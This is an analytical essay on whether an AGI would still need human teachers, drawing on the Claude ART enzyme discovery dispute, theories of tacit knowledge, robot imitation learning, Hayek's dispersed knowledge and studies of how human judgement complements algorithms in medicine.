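Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and chose 20 to study further. One agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have a series of short DNA repeats next to two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown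 protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

Nobody at Anthropic yet knows what ART does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results "very interesting" but preliminary, and noted that they don't demonstrate gene editing. Finding out more will require experiments, and human scientists run all of Anthropic's. Claude currently needs people to do this physical work, but that doesn't show that it needs their knowledge. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has not ruled out letting Claude operate the laboratory equipment itself.

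### What people have found but not published

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their findings, but had used Claude regularly for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his own.

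In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre said he was worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what he had shared. Anthropic replied that it knew of no previously published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre does not claim to have published, so his account is compatible with Anthropic's statement about prior work, which leaves open whether anyone had seen the system before. Whether Mestre's drafts influenced the model remains in dispute. In October, NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that they had.

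According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says his group found the RNA molecules associated with the enzymes by analysing data from a 2022 experiment, and that these are the same data Anthropic says its agents found for themselves. This also makes an independent discovery more plausible, since two careful analysts may well notice the same pattern in the same data. But outsiders can't inspect Claude's training data, so they have only Anthropic's word that the drafts were not in it.

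Whichever account is right, for more than a year a few people in Copenhagen knew something that no published source contained. This is a clear counterexample to the premise that the available record contains everything people know. It is weaker evidence that a system needs people to tell it such things, because if Anthropic's account is correct, Claude found the central observation without them, in roughly 20,000 agent-hours of searching. Asking Mestre would have taken a few minutes, if the system had known to ask him and he had been willing to answer. A scientist who has spent four years on a finding has good reason not to share it with a company that might announce it first.

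If Mestre's suspicion is correct, the system learned from a person who had uploaded the drafts to get help with his own work, not to teach it. This would be an example of a system learning by watching people, and would show why they might stop allowing it. The Insider reports that Mestre is winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other companies' models.

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, made a similar accusation. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. Here too, the people who best knew which approaches were promising had not finished writing them up.

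An unpublished finding usually gives its owner only a temporary lead. Amodei said that a team at Stanford had independently described a system comparable to ART but distinct from it, so several groups were already close to the same discovery. Once any of them publishes, an AGI can read the result. The lead may last for months or years, which matters a great deal to a company racing to develop a treatment, but an AGI depends less on people for such findings as it gets better at making discoveries itself. However, no amount of analysis can recover a finding that depends on something only one person saw, such as an unrecorded laboratory accident.

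### When fewer people publish

All this assumes that people will keep adding to the public record, and the use of AI could change that. For example, a programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot no longer has to ask on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. If the chatbot's answer is wrong and she works out the right one, she may tell only the chatbot, or nobody, so the next programmer can't find her solution by searching the web.

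Some invented numbers show how this could build up. Suppose a thousand programmers each meet one new problem a month, and a tenth of them post their solution, adding 100 answers a month to the public stock. If 5% of the stock goes out of date every month, it settles at 2,000 answers, because 100 then expire each month. Now suppose a chatbot deals with 80% of the problems in private. If a tenth of the remaining 200 programmers post their solutions, only 20 answers are added each month, and the stock shrinks towards 400.

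A chatbot that relied on those public answers would become less useful as they went out of date. People might then go back to investigating problems themselves, and the stock of public answers would partly recover. If they had lost the skill or the habit by then, or didn't notice that the chatbot's answers were getting worse, the decline would continue. The worst case, in which each person gets convenient answers while the knowledge everyone draws on shrinks, is sometimes called knowledge collapse.

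Several things the example leaves out could prevent this. A chatbot could publish the solutions it finds. With software, it can also run the code to see whether it works, so it can discover that a function has changed without reading a forum post about it. And if the programmer typed her correction into a conversation, the AI could still learn it if the company trained on its users' conversations, although the public would have lost her solution. Anthropic's denial that it trained Claude on user transcripts suggests that companies don't always train on these conversations, and the dispute over ART shows how much users may resent it when they think a company has.

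Mathematics offers some evidence that AI can add to the public record as well as reduce what people contribute to it. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of this rise may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose their use of AI. Still, these preprints make what their authors learned from a model available to everyone.

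But more text does not always mean more knowledge. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes how Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. In the first seven weeks of 2026, about one paper in 277 cited a work that does not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Invented or mistaken results are harder to find than invented references, most of which a program can catch by looking them up. A system that trains on those results will absorb the errors, just as models can deteriorate when they train on their own output.

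The volume of work also burdens the people who might correct it. OpenAI had to publish a guide of about 40 pages to its 722 manuscripts, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, told The Verge that even going through the summaries was overwhelming. The Association for Human Mathematics has responded by asking mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. If many of them agreed, OpenAI would lose some of the readers best able to find errors in its results.

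A shrinking public record could increase or reduce what an AGI could learn from people, depending on why it is shrinking. If people keep finding things out but stop publishing them, an AGI would have more reason to ask them. For example, a programmer who worked out the right solution to a problem and kept it to herself could still teach the system something. But if people stop working things out because they accept a chatbot's answer, they have nothing new to tell it.

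## Knowledge that was never written down

Tacit knowledge shows only in what people do, because they have not put it into words or cannot fully do so. A mechanic, for example, may hear that a bearing is about to fail without being able to describe what is different about the sound. Tacit knowledge differs from an unpublished notebook, which is already in words, and from a solution a programmer keeps to herself, which she could type out if anyone asked.

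An AGI that learned only from text would still have a great deal of unwritten knowledge to learn from people. But an AGI could also learn by watching people work and by practising, so whether people would still need to teach it a particular piece of knowledge depends partly on why that knowledge was never written down.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so, for example that Paris is the capital of France, from knowing how to do something, for example how to swim. He argued that knowing how does not consist in knowing facts. Suppose a person could act intelligently only by first thinking of the right rule. Thinking of the right rule is also something people do well or badly, so she would need a second rule for that, a third rule for thinking of the second, and so on, and she would never get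 started.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes his opening example, in which a person can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually can't say how. A witness can still put together a likeness from a police Identikit, a set of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines, because she can tell when a drawing matches what she remembers. So a person who can't answer an open question may be able to answer a series of easy ones. If each choice between two sets of faces halved the possibilities, twenty choices would find one face in a million. An AGI could draw the faces, but it would still need the witness to pick the ones that match her memory.

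Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected Ryle's distinction in *Knowing How* (2001). On their view, knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a particular way of riding is a way for you to ride. They pointed out that "she knows how to ride" has the same grammar as "she knows where to park", which plainly reports knowledge of a fact. They also denied that the regress arises, because people use facts without first calling them to mind. For example, you can turn a door handle, knowing that this opens the door, without thinking about that fact.

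A beginner can watch a cyclist, know that *that* is a way to ride, and still fall off, which is a problem for the view that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact. Stanley and Williamson answered that she knows the fact, but not under a "practical mode of presentation". To a follower of Ryle, knowing it in that way looks the same as having the ability to ride, which is what Ryle took knowing how to be.

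Resolving this debate would not settle whether an AGI needs teachers. If Stanley and Williamson are right, knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing a fact, but nobody can learn that fact just by reading a sentence. If Ryle is right, it is an ability, and people acquire many abilities by practising alone.

### Why people leave things unsaid

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied scientists at work since the 1970s, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it goes unstated. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could tell each other but don't, because they are keeping it secret or don't realise the other person lacks it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, such as how close to stand to a stranger, belongs to a community's practices, and people acquire it by taking part in them.

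An editorial in Nature gives an example of the relational kind. Russian physicists had hung sapphire cylinders from fine fibres, and Western laboratories could not match their results. One of the Russian papers mentioned a "fatty film" on the fibres, but not where the grease came from. The Western researchers struggled with various lubricants for years before they learned that one member of the Russian group sometimes ran the fibre across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. He could have explained this in one sentence, and a camera in the laboratory would have shown it.

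Collective knowledge is harder to put into a sentence. Collins (1974) gives an example from school algebra in *The TEA Set*. A man can sensibly say that Mr Jones taught him to solve equations in the third week of January 1947, because Mr Jones gave him rules such as "change side, change sign", but not that Mr Jones taught him to use symbols that week. To use symbols, he also had to know that *x* means the same in chalk as in ink and on any day of the week, and that a capital *X* sometimes means something else. No one could list all such rules.

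Nobody gave language models that list either, yet they use *x* correctly because they were trained on millions of pages by people who follow the rules. A model can learn a practice from text if the practice leaves enough traces there, so the harder cases are practices that leave few.

Collins holds that physics can explain how a cyclist balances, but that riders can't calculate fast enough to use the explanation. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, thinks the obstacle is one of principle. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, who carves an ox in a 2,300-year-old Chinese story. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has just used, which depends on the earlier angle. Cheng concludes that no set of rules could capture the skill. But physicists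 routinely use differential equations to describe quantities that continuously affect each other. A computer may be able to solve such equations fast enough to guide the knife, though a cook can't. If Collins is right that the obstacle is speed of calculation, it is a smaller obstacle for machines than for people.

### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

Collins's best-known evidence comes from his study of the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory first got to work in early 1968 but kept secret until 1970. Other laboratories then tried to copy it. By Collins's account, the equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

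Yet scientists who worked only from the journals built devices that looked right but produced no beam, Collins said in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), although he thought the published information was very good. His 1985 book *Changing Order*, in a passage quoted on a web page titled *Collins*, states that no scientist succeeded "by using only information found in published or other written sources", and that everyone who did succeed had learned something crucial from personal contact.

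The problem was the length of one wire. The laser needs a very short pulse of electricity, which comes from a capacitor about the size of a car battery. On a circuit diagram, the lead from the capacitor to the top electrode is just a line. A physicist working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the lead long. A long lead has more inductance, so it resists sudden changes in current more, and this was enough to stop the laser working. People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, which kept the lead short.

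According to *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026), a builder could copy that frame without knowing anything about inductance. The two arrangements were at first just different traditions, and physicists explained the difference only later. So instructions that experts considered complete left out something essential, and some people who had the missing knowledge didn't know they had it. For a while, the written record didn't contain everything people knew about this laser.

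The case is much weaker evidence that such knowledge can't be written down, since "keep the lead short" is now in print. It is also weak evidence that a builder needs a teacher. The Canadians built the first laser of this kind without a working one to visit, and a visitor who copied their frame may have learned only by looking, which fits the reading that watching is enough. The physicists who failed were also very different from an AGI. Textbooks of the time explained inductance, and a system that connected them with the diagram might have identified the lead's length as a missing detail.

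Even so, it would have had many other details to ask about. Suppose twenty features of the apparatus are equally likely to be at fault. Identifying the faulty one takes about 4.3 bits of information. Rebuilding the laser with one feature changed provides only about 0.3 bits on average, because nineteen times out of twenty it fails again. Comparing the failed laser with a working one could rule out most of the twenty in an afternoon. Asking the owner might be less useful than inspecting the working laser, if the owner has never thought about the frame.

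In principle, the builder can do without both. Polanyi thought that a person searching for a solution needs an unspoken sense of where it lies. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, replied that the search needs only a way to generate candidates and a test that recognises success. Builders of a TEA laser have an excellent test, since its beam can make the laboratory wall smoke. But the strongest systems built on Simon's plan, such as the Go program AlphaGo, developed tacit knowledge of their own. Chuma and colleagues point out that these systems steer their search by learned judgements that nobody can state.

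### Following a rule without stating it

In the 1980s developers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. Cheng says this approach failed because the rules captured only the shallowest part of what specialists knew. He also argues that since expert systems were weaker than language models, no readable set of rules could match a language model. That doesn't follow, because there may be better rules than the ones people wrote forty years ago. But the history does show why present systems have an advantage. They learn from examples, so nobody has to state the rules.

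Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Suppose two networks both answer "Paris" to every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. One has memorised each question with its answer, while the other uses a single internal structure to answer them all. Only the second has tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. Their answers to these questions are identical, but you can tell the networks apart by interfering with them, because changing one memorised pair alters one answer, while changing the shared structure alters them all.

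Davies himself thought that neural networks couldn't meet this standard, because they represent a word differently in different contexts. The word "coffee" produces one pattern in "drinking coffee" and another in "a cup of coffee", so nothing common to both could trigger a shared structure. Budding answers that similar patterns are enough, and that language models place words with similar meanings close together. As evidence, she cites an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited a model to locate the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then wrote that a person walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate.

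Budding calls the evidence preliminary and leaves open whether such a structure counts as knowledge in any stronger sense. Her claim is also about how a model stores a rule, not where the model learned it. A model can know the location of the Eiffel Tower tacitly in this sense, even though guidebooks state it. So she doesn't show that a model has the knowledge the laser builders had, but she does weaken one reason for thinking it never could, which is that nobody can put that knowledge into words.

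A model may even be able to put unwritten knowledge into words. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models can make cultural habits explicit, such as what silence means in a Finnish conversation compared with an Italian one. But people have written about Finnish silence, so a better test is whether a model can explain what experts do but struggle to explain themselves.

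### Learning from what experts do

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, using excerpts from 700 real conversations between mathematics tutors and children in grades one to five. Each excerpt ends with a child's mistake. In one, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the child answers that Mike has ten left. The original tutor, a novice, called the answer a good try and awarded a point. An expert, asked later how to respond, suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

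Wang and colleagues had already collected these expert answers. They had also interviewed four expert tutors about how they decide what to say, and had turned the interviews into a three-step guide: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues took this guide as the measure of what experts can put into words. They then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write its own guides. It wrote one without seeing any conversations. It wrote the others after seeing 320 conversations with the novice's and the expert's answers, and was told either to keep to three steps or to use any number.

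In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each guide to respond to 122 mistakes it hadn't seen. In the second, people with no experience of tutoring mathematics read one of the guides, or none, and responded to five mistakes each. Between 85 and 99 people in each group remained in the analysis. GPT-4o scored every response from 0 to 10 for how useful and caring it was and, in the first experiment, also for how human it sounded.

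| Guide | Model's answers: gain over no guide | Novices' answers: points below the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Model, no conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Model, conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Model, conversations, free length | 0.72 | −0.09 |

Novices who had read the best guide wrote answers that scored about as well as the experts' own, averaged over usefulness and caring. On the same average, that guide scored about half a point higher than the one from the interviews.

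Most of that half-point came from caring. The two guides did not differ reliably in how useful the novices' answers were. The model's guide tells tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of the answers did, with something like "Good try". The guide from the interviews mentions encouragement only as one of about ten options under a broader heading. An experienced tutor could surely have said "start with something kind" if anyone had asked for a short list of tips, so the result may reflect the layout of the interview guide more than what experts can't put into words.

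Some of the extracted knowledge had already been published. When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o general tips on correcting students, taken from two public web pages, its answers scored about as high overall as they did with the best guide. But they were less useful, which suggests that the conversations supplied something specific to mathematics.

Another reason for caution is that a model did the scoring. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample, and overall their ranking agreed fairly well with the model's (a correlation of 0.71), but less well on usefulness (0.54). Nobody measured whether children learned more. The study covers one subject and one short session, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that tutoring is easier to observe than, say, negotiation.

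Still, the results support the idea that a model can learn from behaviour, and stronger models seem to do it better. Two Claude models from 2025 reproduced the main findings of the first experiment, while an older, weaker one wrote guides that didn't help. An AGI should do better than any of them. A limited number of examples also seemed to be enough. Guides based on one to three conversations were unreliable, but beyond a certain number, more conversations didn't consistently improve the results.

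However, the experts wrote their answers because researchers asked how they would respond, which is closer to demonstrating than to being overheard at work. Under the definition used here, that is a form of teaching, and it is close to what developers buy when they pay specialists to write model answers. Showing that watching is enough would take a different experiment, one that used only recordings of experts working with real children.

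### Advice and hands at the laboratory bench

Laboratory work involves both knowledge people can put into words and manual skill. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) gives models and expert virologists written, practical questions about laboratory work. A model that outscored the experts on such a test would have learned from text much of what they learned by practice. That would be strong evidence against the idea that practical knowledge never gets written down, but it wouldn't show that the model could help someone else do the work.

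In a randomised trial, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) gave 153 novices laboratory tasks, with help from either mid-2025 language models or the internet alone. Four people with a model (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without one (6.6%). The trial therefore gives no sign that the models made completion much more likely, but so few people succeeded that it can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

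A model could do very well on the test and still make no difference in the trial. Whoever writes a test question has already noticed the problem and described the relevant details. At the bench, the novice has to notice that something looks wrong, describe it to the model, understand the reply and follow the advice with unpractised hands. Small failures also add up across steps. Someone who gets each of ten steps right nine times out of ten will complete all ten only about a third of the time.

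The novices' failure is a poor guide to what an AGI would lack. They may have failed because they couldn't tell the model what was in front of them. A system with its own cameras and robot arms would not depend on their descriptions, but it would have to learn the manual skill itself.

### How robots learn physical skills

The most direct way to teach a robot is to steer it. A person moves its arms with hand controls, or guides a second pair of arms that the robot copies, while the robot records its camera images and joint movements. Developers then train a network to take each image and produce the movement the person made. This method, called imitation learning, resembles training on text, with movements in place of words. Cheng credits imitation learning and reinforcement learning with progress in robotics that hand-written rules never achieved.

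A robot that learns by copying a skilled person sees few examples of how to recover from mistakes, because a skilled person rarely makes them. If the robot's grip slips, it ends up in a position it wasn't trained on, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Even if the chance of a slip is only 1% at each step, a task of 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one. One remedy is for a person to watch the robot, take over when it goes wrong and show it how to recover. Developers then add these corrections, which flawless demonstrations lack, to the training data.

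Video of people using their hands is far more plentiful than recordings of people steering robots, and nobody has to make it specially. But a video of someone opening a jar doesn't show how hard she gripped the lid, and it contains no commands for a robot's motors. Developers can estimate the positions of her fingers and translate them into movements of a mechanical hand, which usually has a different shape. They can also train a network to predict what will happen next in a video, then use a smaller set of robot recordings to connect those predictions to commands. Both methods can reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs, but it may still need some.

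A robot can also learn by practising. It can check whether a jar has opened, just as builders of the TEA laser could check whether it worked, so it can try different grips and keep those that succeed. It can make many of these attempts in simulation, though a grip that works on a simulated lid may fail on a sticky real one. Demonstrations speed up learning by saving the robot from starting with random movements, but an AGI that learned quickly from its own attempts would need fewer of them.

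Some somatic knowledge, such as how a surgeon steadies her hand or a cyclist shifts her weight, would be of little use to a machine. A robot with a steadier arm or a lower centre of gravity has different problems to solve. It would need to know how humans do these things mainly to help people, for instance to teach a child to ride a bicycle.

### The judgement of a community

Practice helps less when people disagree about what counts as success. After studying the TEA laser, Collins turned to gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Joseph Weber claimed to have detected in the 1960s. Collins told Physics Today he realised he couldn't identify which laboratories had a working detector, because the physicists were arguing about exactly that. Repeating Weber's experiment didn't settle the argument, since they also disagreed about which repetitions had been done properly. They eventually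 reached broad agreement by arguing about Weber's data and statistics.

Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to judge such disputes mainly by talking in small groups whose members trust each other, and that language models have no access to this talk. Their main example is a paper that Collins sent to several gravitational-wave physicists, which argued that the standard detectors, which send light through a vacuum, could not work. Its author was a physics professor, and one respondent called the paper professionally done, but the physicists still recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it.

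Their reasons included never having heard of the author or the journal, the author's thin record of achievement, and the way the journal's authors kept citing each other. They also saw the paper as a typical attack on relativity, of a kind long out of date. Collins and Thorne regard nearly all of these judgements as tacit. They note that even a measure of self-citation would need someone to decide how much is too much.

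Several of these reasons do leave traces in writing, though. A program can look up an author's record and count who cites whom, and Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from text. They object that such statistics would rule out every radical idea at the start, while physicists keep in mind what one of them called "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein". This is a fair criticism of a system that relies only on such statistics. But the physicists needed a shortcut because they had far too much to read. An AGI with time to read the whole paper could check the argument about light paths, which the physicists chose not to do.

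Collins and Thorne also think that models seem to grow cleverer mainly because people keep writing more down. To test this, they altered the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes. One holds a car and the other two each hold a goat. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat. The contestant should switch to the remaining box, which has a two-thirds chance of holding the car. In their version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All twenty models they tried in April 2025 recommended switching, but the ten people whose answers they analysed all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, in which case the original box is the better bet of the two still closed.

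The comparison between people and models was uneven. Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle to the people first, which may have led them to look for a twist, and set aside four of the fourteen human replies. Plenty of stories describe survivors who need food more than cars, so the models probably had the relevant knowledge and failed to use it. Those models are also old. Collins and Thorne expected later models to pass once their paper had been discussed, so a correct answer today wouldn't show which explanation is right.

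Mathematics is a harder case for their argument, because GPT-6 Astra proved results that nobody had written down. They accept that machines may contribute to what they call hypernormal science, in which everyone agrees on the rules and progress means solving set puzzles. A problem whose solution a computer can check fits that description well. This limits their claim to fields where the rules are still in dispute, and Monty Hall puzzles provide little evidence about those fields.

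Collins and Thorne leave open the possibility that models could learn from speech. They imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their conversations, as Collins did over 45 years. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) describes what he gained as "interactional expertise", the ability to talk physics with physicists. Collins and Thorne doubt that this would be enough, because Collins still lacked the general apprenticeship in physics that comes before the specialism. They also worry that a model taking in speech from everywhere would have nothing like the boundaries that experts maintain around their discussions.

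Both problems are about which conversations a system hears and in what order. An AGI that could follow speech might start with students and move on to specialists, as people do. It would need their permission to be in the room, and would learn more if they answered its questions. The physicists let Collins in and answered his. If they only tolerated an AGI, it could still learn a good deal from how they argued with each other, as new students do before they dare to speak.

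Such a system could only learn from experts who were still practising, and some skills can fade when machines take over part of the work. Chuma and colleagues cite a 2025 study of experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After a few months of working with AI assistance, the doctors found fewer of the growths that can turn into cancer when they worked without it than they had before. The skill they had lost was in no textbook, so a later system could recover it from them only if someone had recorded them at work before they lost it.

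## Facts that only particular people hold

A hospital porter may know that the second lift has been stuck since lunch. This is easy to put into words, but if nobody has written it down, a system that had learned every skill in medicine would still not know it. Such facts are private information. If an AGI asks the porter which lift to use, it learns something small from his answer.

### Hayek and the man on the spot

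The economist Friedrich Hayek based his case against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) on this kind of knowledge. He granted that a well-chosen body of experts might have the best scientific knowledge available, but he thought practically everyone has some "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" that others lack. For example, one person knows of an idle machine. A shipper makes his living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half-empty, and an estate agent by knowing of temporary opportunities.

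Hayek argued that a planner can't gather this knowledge as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality. A table might show 400 tonnes of coal in a district but not that half of it is wet and behind a locked gate. He concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", who can learn what he needs to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises and users economise, though hardly any of them know why.

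Hayek's example of a tin shortage supports the view that watching people is enough. Nobody explains the shortage to the people who use tin, and an AGI could read the price as well as they can. The price doesn't show why tin is scarce, though. Hayek was right that someone who makes tin cans can ignore the cause, but a company deciding whether to open a new mine would want to know whether it was a strike or an exhausted seam.

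The obvious reply to Hayek is that sensors, records and constant communication could now bring the scattered facts together. Planners in 1945 needed statistical totals because no office could read everything. An AGI could instead read the gauge on every machine and the cargo list of every ship. Hayek allowed that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the solution that prices bring about.

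Some facts come into existence only when people act. A factory manager may not know whether her night shift could handle a rush order until a customer asks for one and she talks to the crew. A shipper discovers half-empty steamers because he profits from them, and if nobody profited, perhaps nobody would look. Other facts already exist but stay hidden until someone has a reason to disclose them. Hayek wrote that people's special knowledge is useful only if the decisions that depend on it are left to them or made with their "active coöperation".

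This argument is more persuasive against a government ministry than against an AGI. An AGI could take over the shipper's search and call every captain in port every hour. But the captains would still have to answer, and the manager would still have to ask her crew. Sensors are best at recording the state of objects, such as how full a hold is. They are worse at capturing what someone saw yesterday where there was no camera, or what a customer said on the phone.

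### How a less accurate person can help

An AGI would usually be a better judge than the person it asks. She can help it anyway, provided that her judgement carries information about the outcome beyond what the system's inputs already give. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, put this condition formally. Let $X$ be the inputs available to the system, $Y$ the outcome and $\hat{Y}$ the expert's judgement. The expert adds nothing if

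$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X,$$

which means that among cases with the same inputs, her judgement and the outcome are statistically independent.

Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk of some disease, and 100 of them are ill. A nurse who has talked to them flags 60 of the ill patients and 90 of the well ones. Of the 150 flagged patients, 60 are ill, so a flag raises the risk to 40%. Of the 850 unflagged patients, 40 are ill, so the lack of a flag lowers the risk to about 4.7%.

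Her flags, treated as diagnoses, are right for 870 patients, while a system that called everyone well would be right for 900. But her flags separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, which the system can't do. If she had flagged 15% of the ill and 15% of the well, the risk would have stayed at 10% among both flagged and unflagged patients, and her flags would have been useless.

Even informative flags are useful only if they change a decision. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the value of human judgement by how much it would improve the decisions of a perfectly rational decision-maker who already has the AI's prediction. Suppose missing an ill patient does four units of harm and treating a well one does one. The best policy is then to treat anyone whose risk is above 20%. Without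 the flags, the system treats nobody, which does 400 units of harm. With them, it treats the 150 flagged patients. Treating the well ones does 90 units of harm and missing 40 ill patients does another 160, so the flags prevent 150 units. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%. Only 40% of the flagged patients are ill, so the system would still treat nobody and the flags would prevent no harm.

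Measuring a question's value in bits can lead to a different conclusion. The expected information gain from asking the nurse is only about 0.09 bits per patient. Cooper and colleagues subtracted 0.2 bits for each question, so a system following their rule would not ask her.

A person can help an AI system by knowing a relevant fact that it lacks or, when the system isn't making the best use of its inputs, by reasoning better from the same facts. In chess, where the board shows everything, only better reasoning could help. An AGI has by definition caught up with people at reasoning, so the people worth asking would mostly be those who know something relevant that it doesn't.

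### A test in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues tested their condition on 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or gut between 2014 and 2018. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which combines nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has liver disease. An admission counted as correct if the patient then needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. Sending a patient home counted as a mistake if the patient died or had to come back within 30 days.

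The doctors' decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone who scored above 2 would have been right 66% of the time, and using a threshold of 7 would have been right 79% of the time. Most of the doctors' errors came from caution. They admitted 86% of all patients, including 99% of those who did badly, while a threshold of 7 would have admitted only 73% of those who did badly.

Alur and colleagues tested whether the doctors knew anything useful that the score left out. They paired patients who were identical on all nine facts and swapped the doctors' decisions within some of the pairs. If the doctors had no other useful information, a swap should have been as likely to improve the decisions as to make them worse. A swap would have made a difference in 44 of 1,000 pairs, because the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two did badly. In 42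 of those 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who did badly.

That is strong evidence that the doctors used something beyond the nine facts. The test doesn't show what it was, but one plausible example is whether the patient takes blood thinners. These drugs make bleeding worse, and the score doesn't include them. A patient who seldom sees a doctor may have no record of taking them, but an emergency doctor can ask.

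One weakness is that admission can affect the outcome, since a patient has to be in hospital to have an urgent procedure there. Alur and colleagues reply that a specialist, rather than the admitting doctor, usually decides on the procedure, and that they counted patients who were sent home and came back. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on data from the same patients in a later paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. They sorted the patients into seven groups so that no decision tree with up to three successive questions could do much to separate patients within a group. Among 724 patients held back for testing, the doctors' decisions still correlated with the outcomes within these groups. But adding the decisions to the predictions reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136,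 a difference that could be due to chance.

The doctors' knowledge therefore seems to matter a good deal for some patients and little for most. One policy that Alur and colleagues describe consults the doctor for only one group of patients and automates 86% of decisions. It catches 97.4% of the patients who do badly, slightly fewer than the doctors do, but admits 54% of the others, compared with the doctors' 77%. These figures may be too favourable, because the researchers compared more than 2,000 possible policies on the same 724 patients. A similar pattern appears in X-ray reading. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) found that human judgement could improve an algorithm's readings for nearly 30% of patients, whom they could identify in advance.

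This evidence compares doctors with systems that use very little information. An AGI in the same emergency room could read the patient's whole file, watch her on camera and ask her about blood thinners itself. The doctor may have done better than the score largely because he could talk to the patient. If so, the evidence shows more about the patient's value as a source of information than about the doctor's value.

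### How the combination can still fail

Useful information is not enough if the people or systems involved use it badly. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' $g = 0.64$) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$). Hedges' $g$ expresses the gap in performance in standard deviations.

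People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task ($g = 0.46$), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, but people who saw the AI's answers reached only 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 81%, and together they reached 90%.

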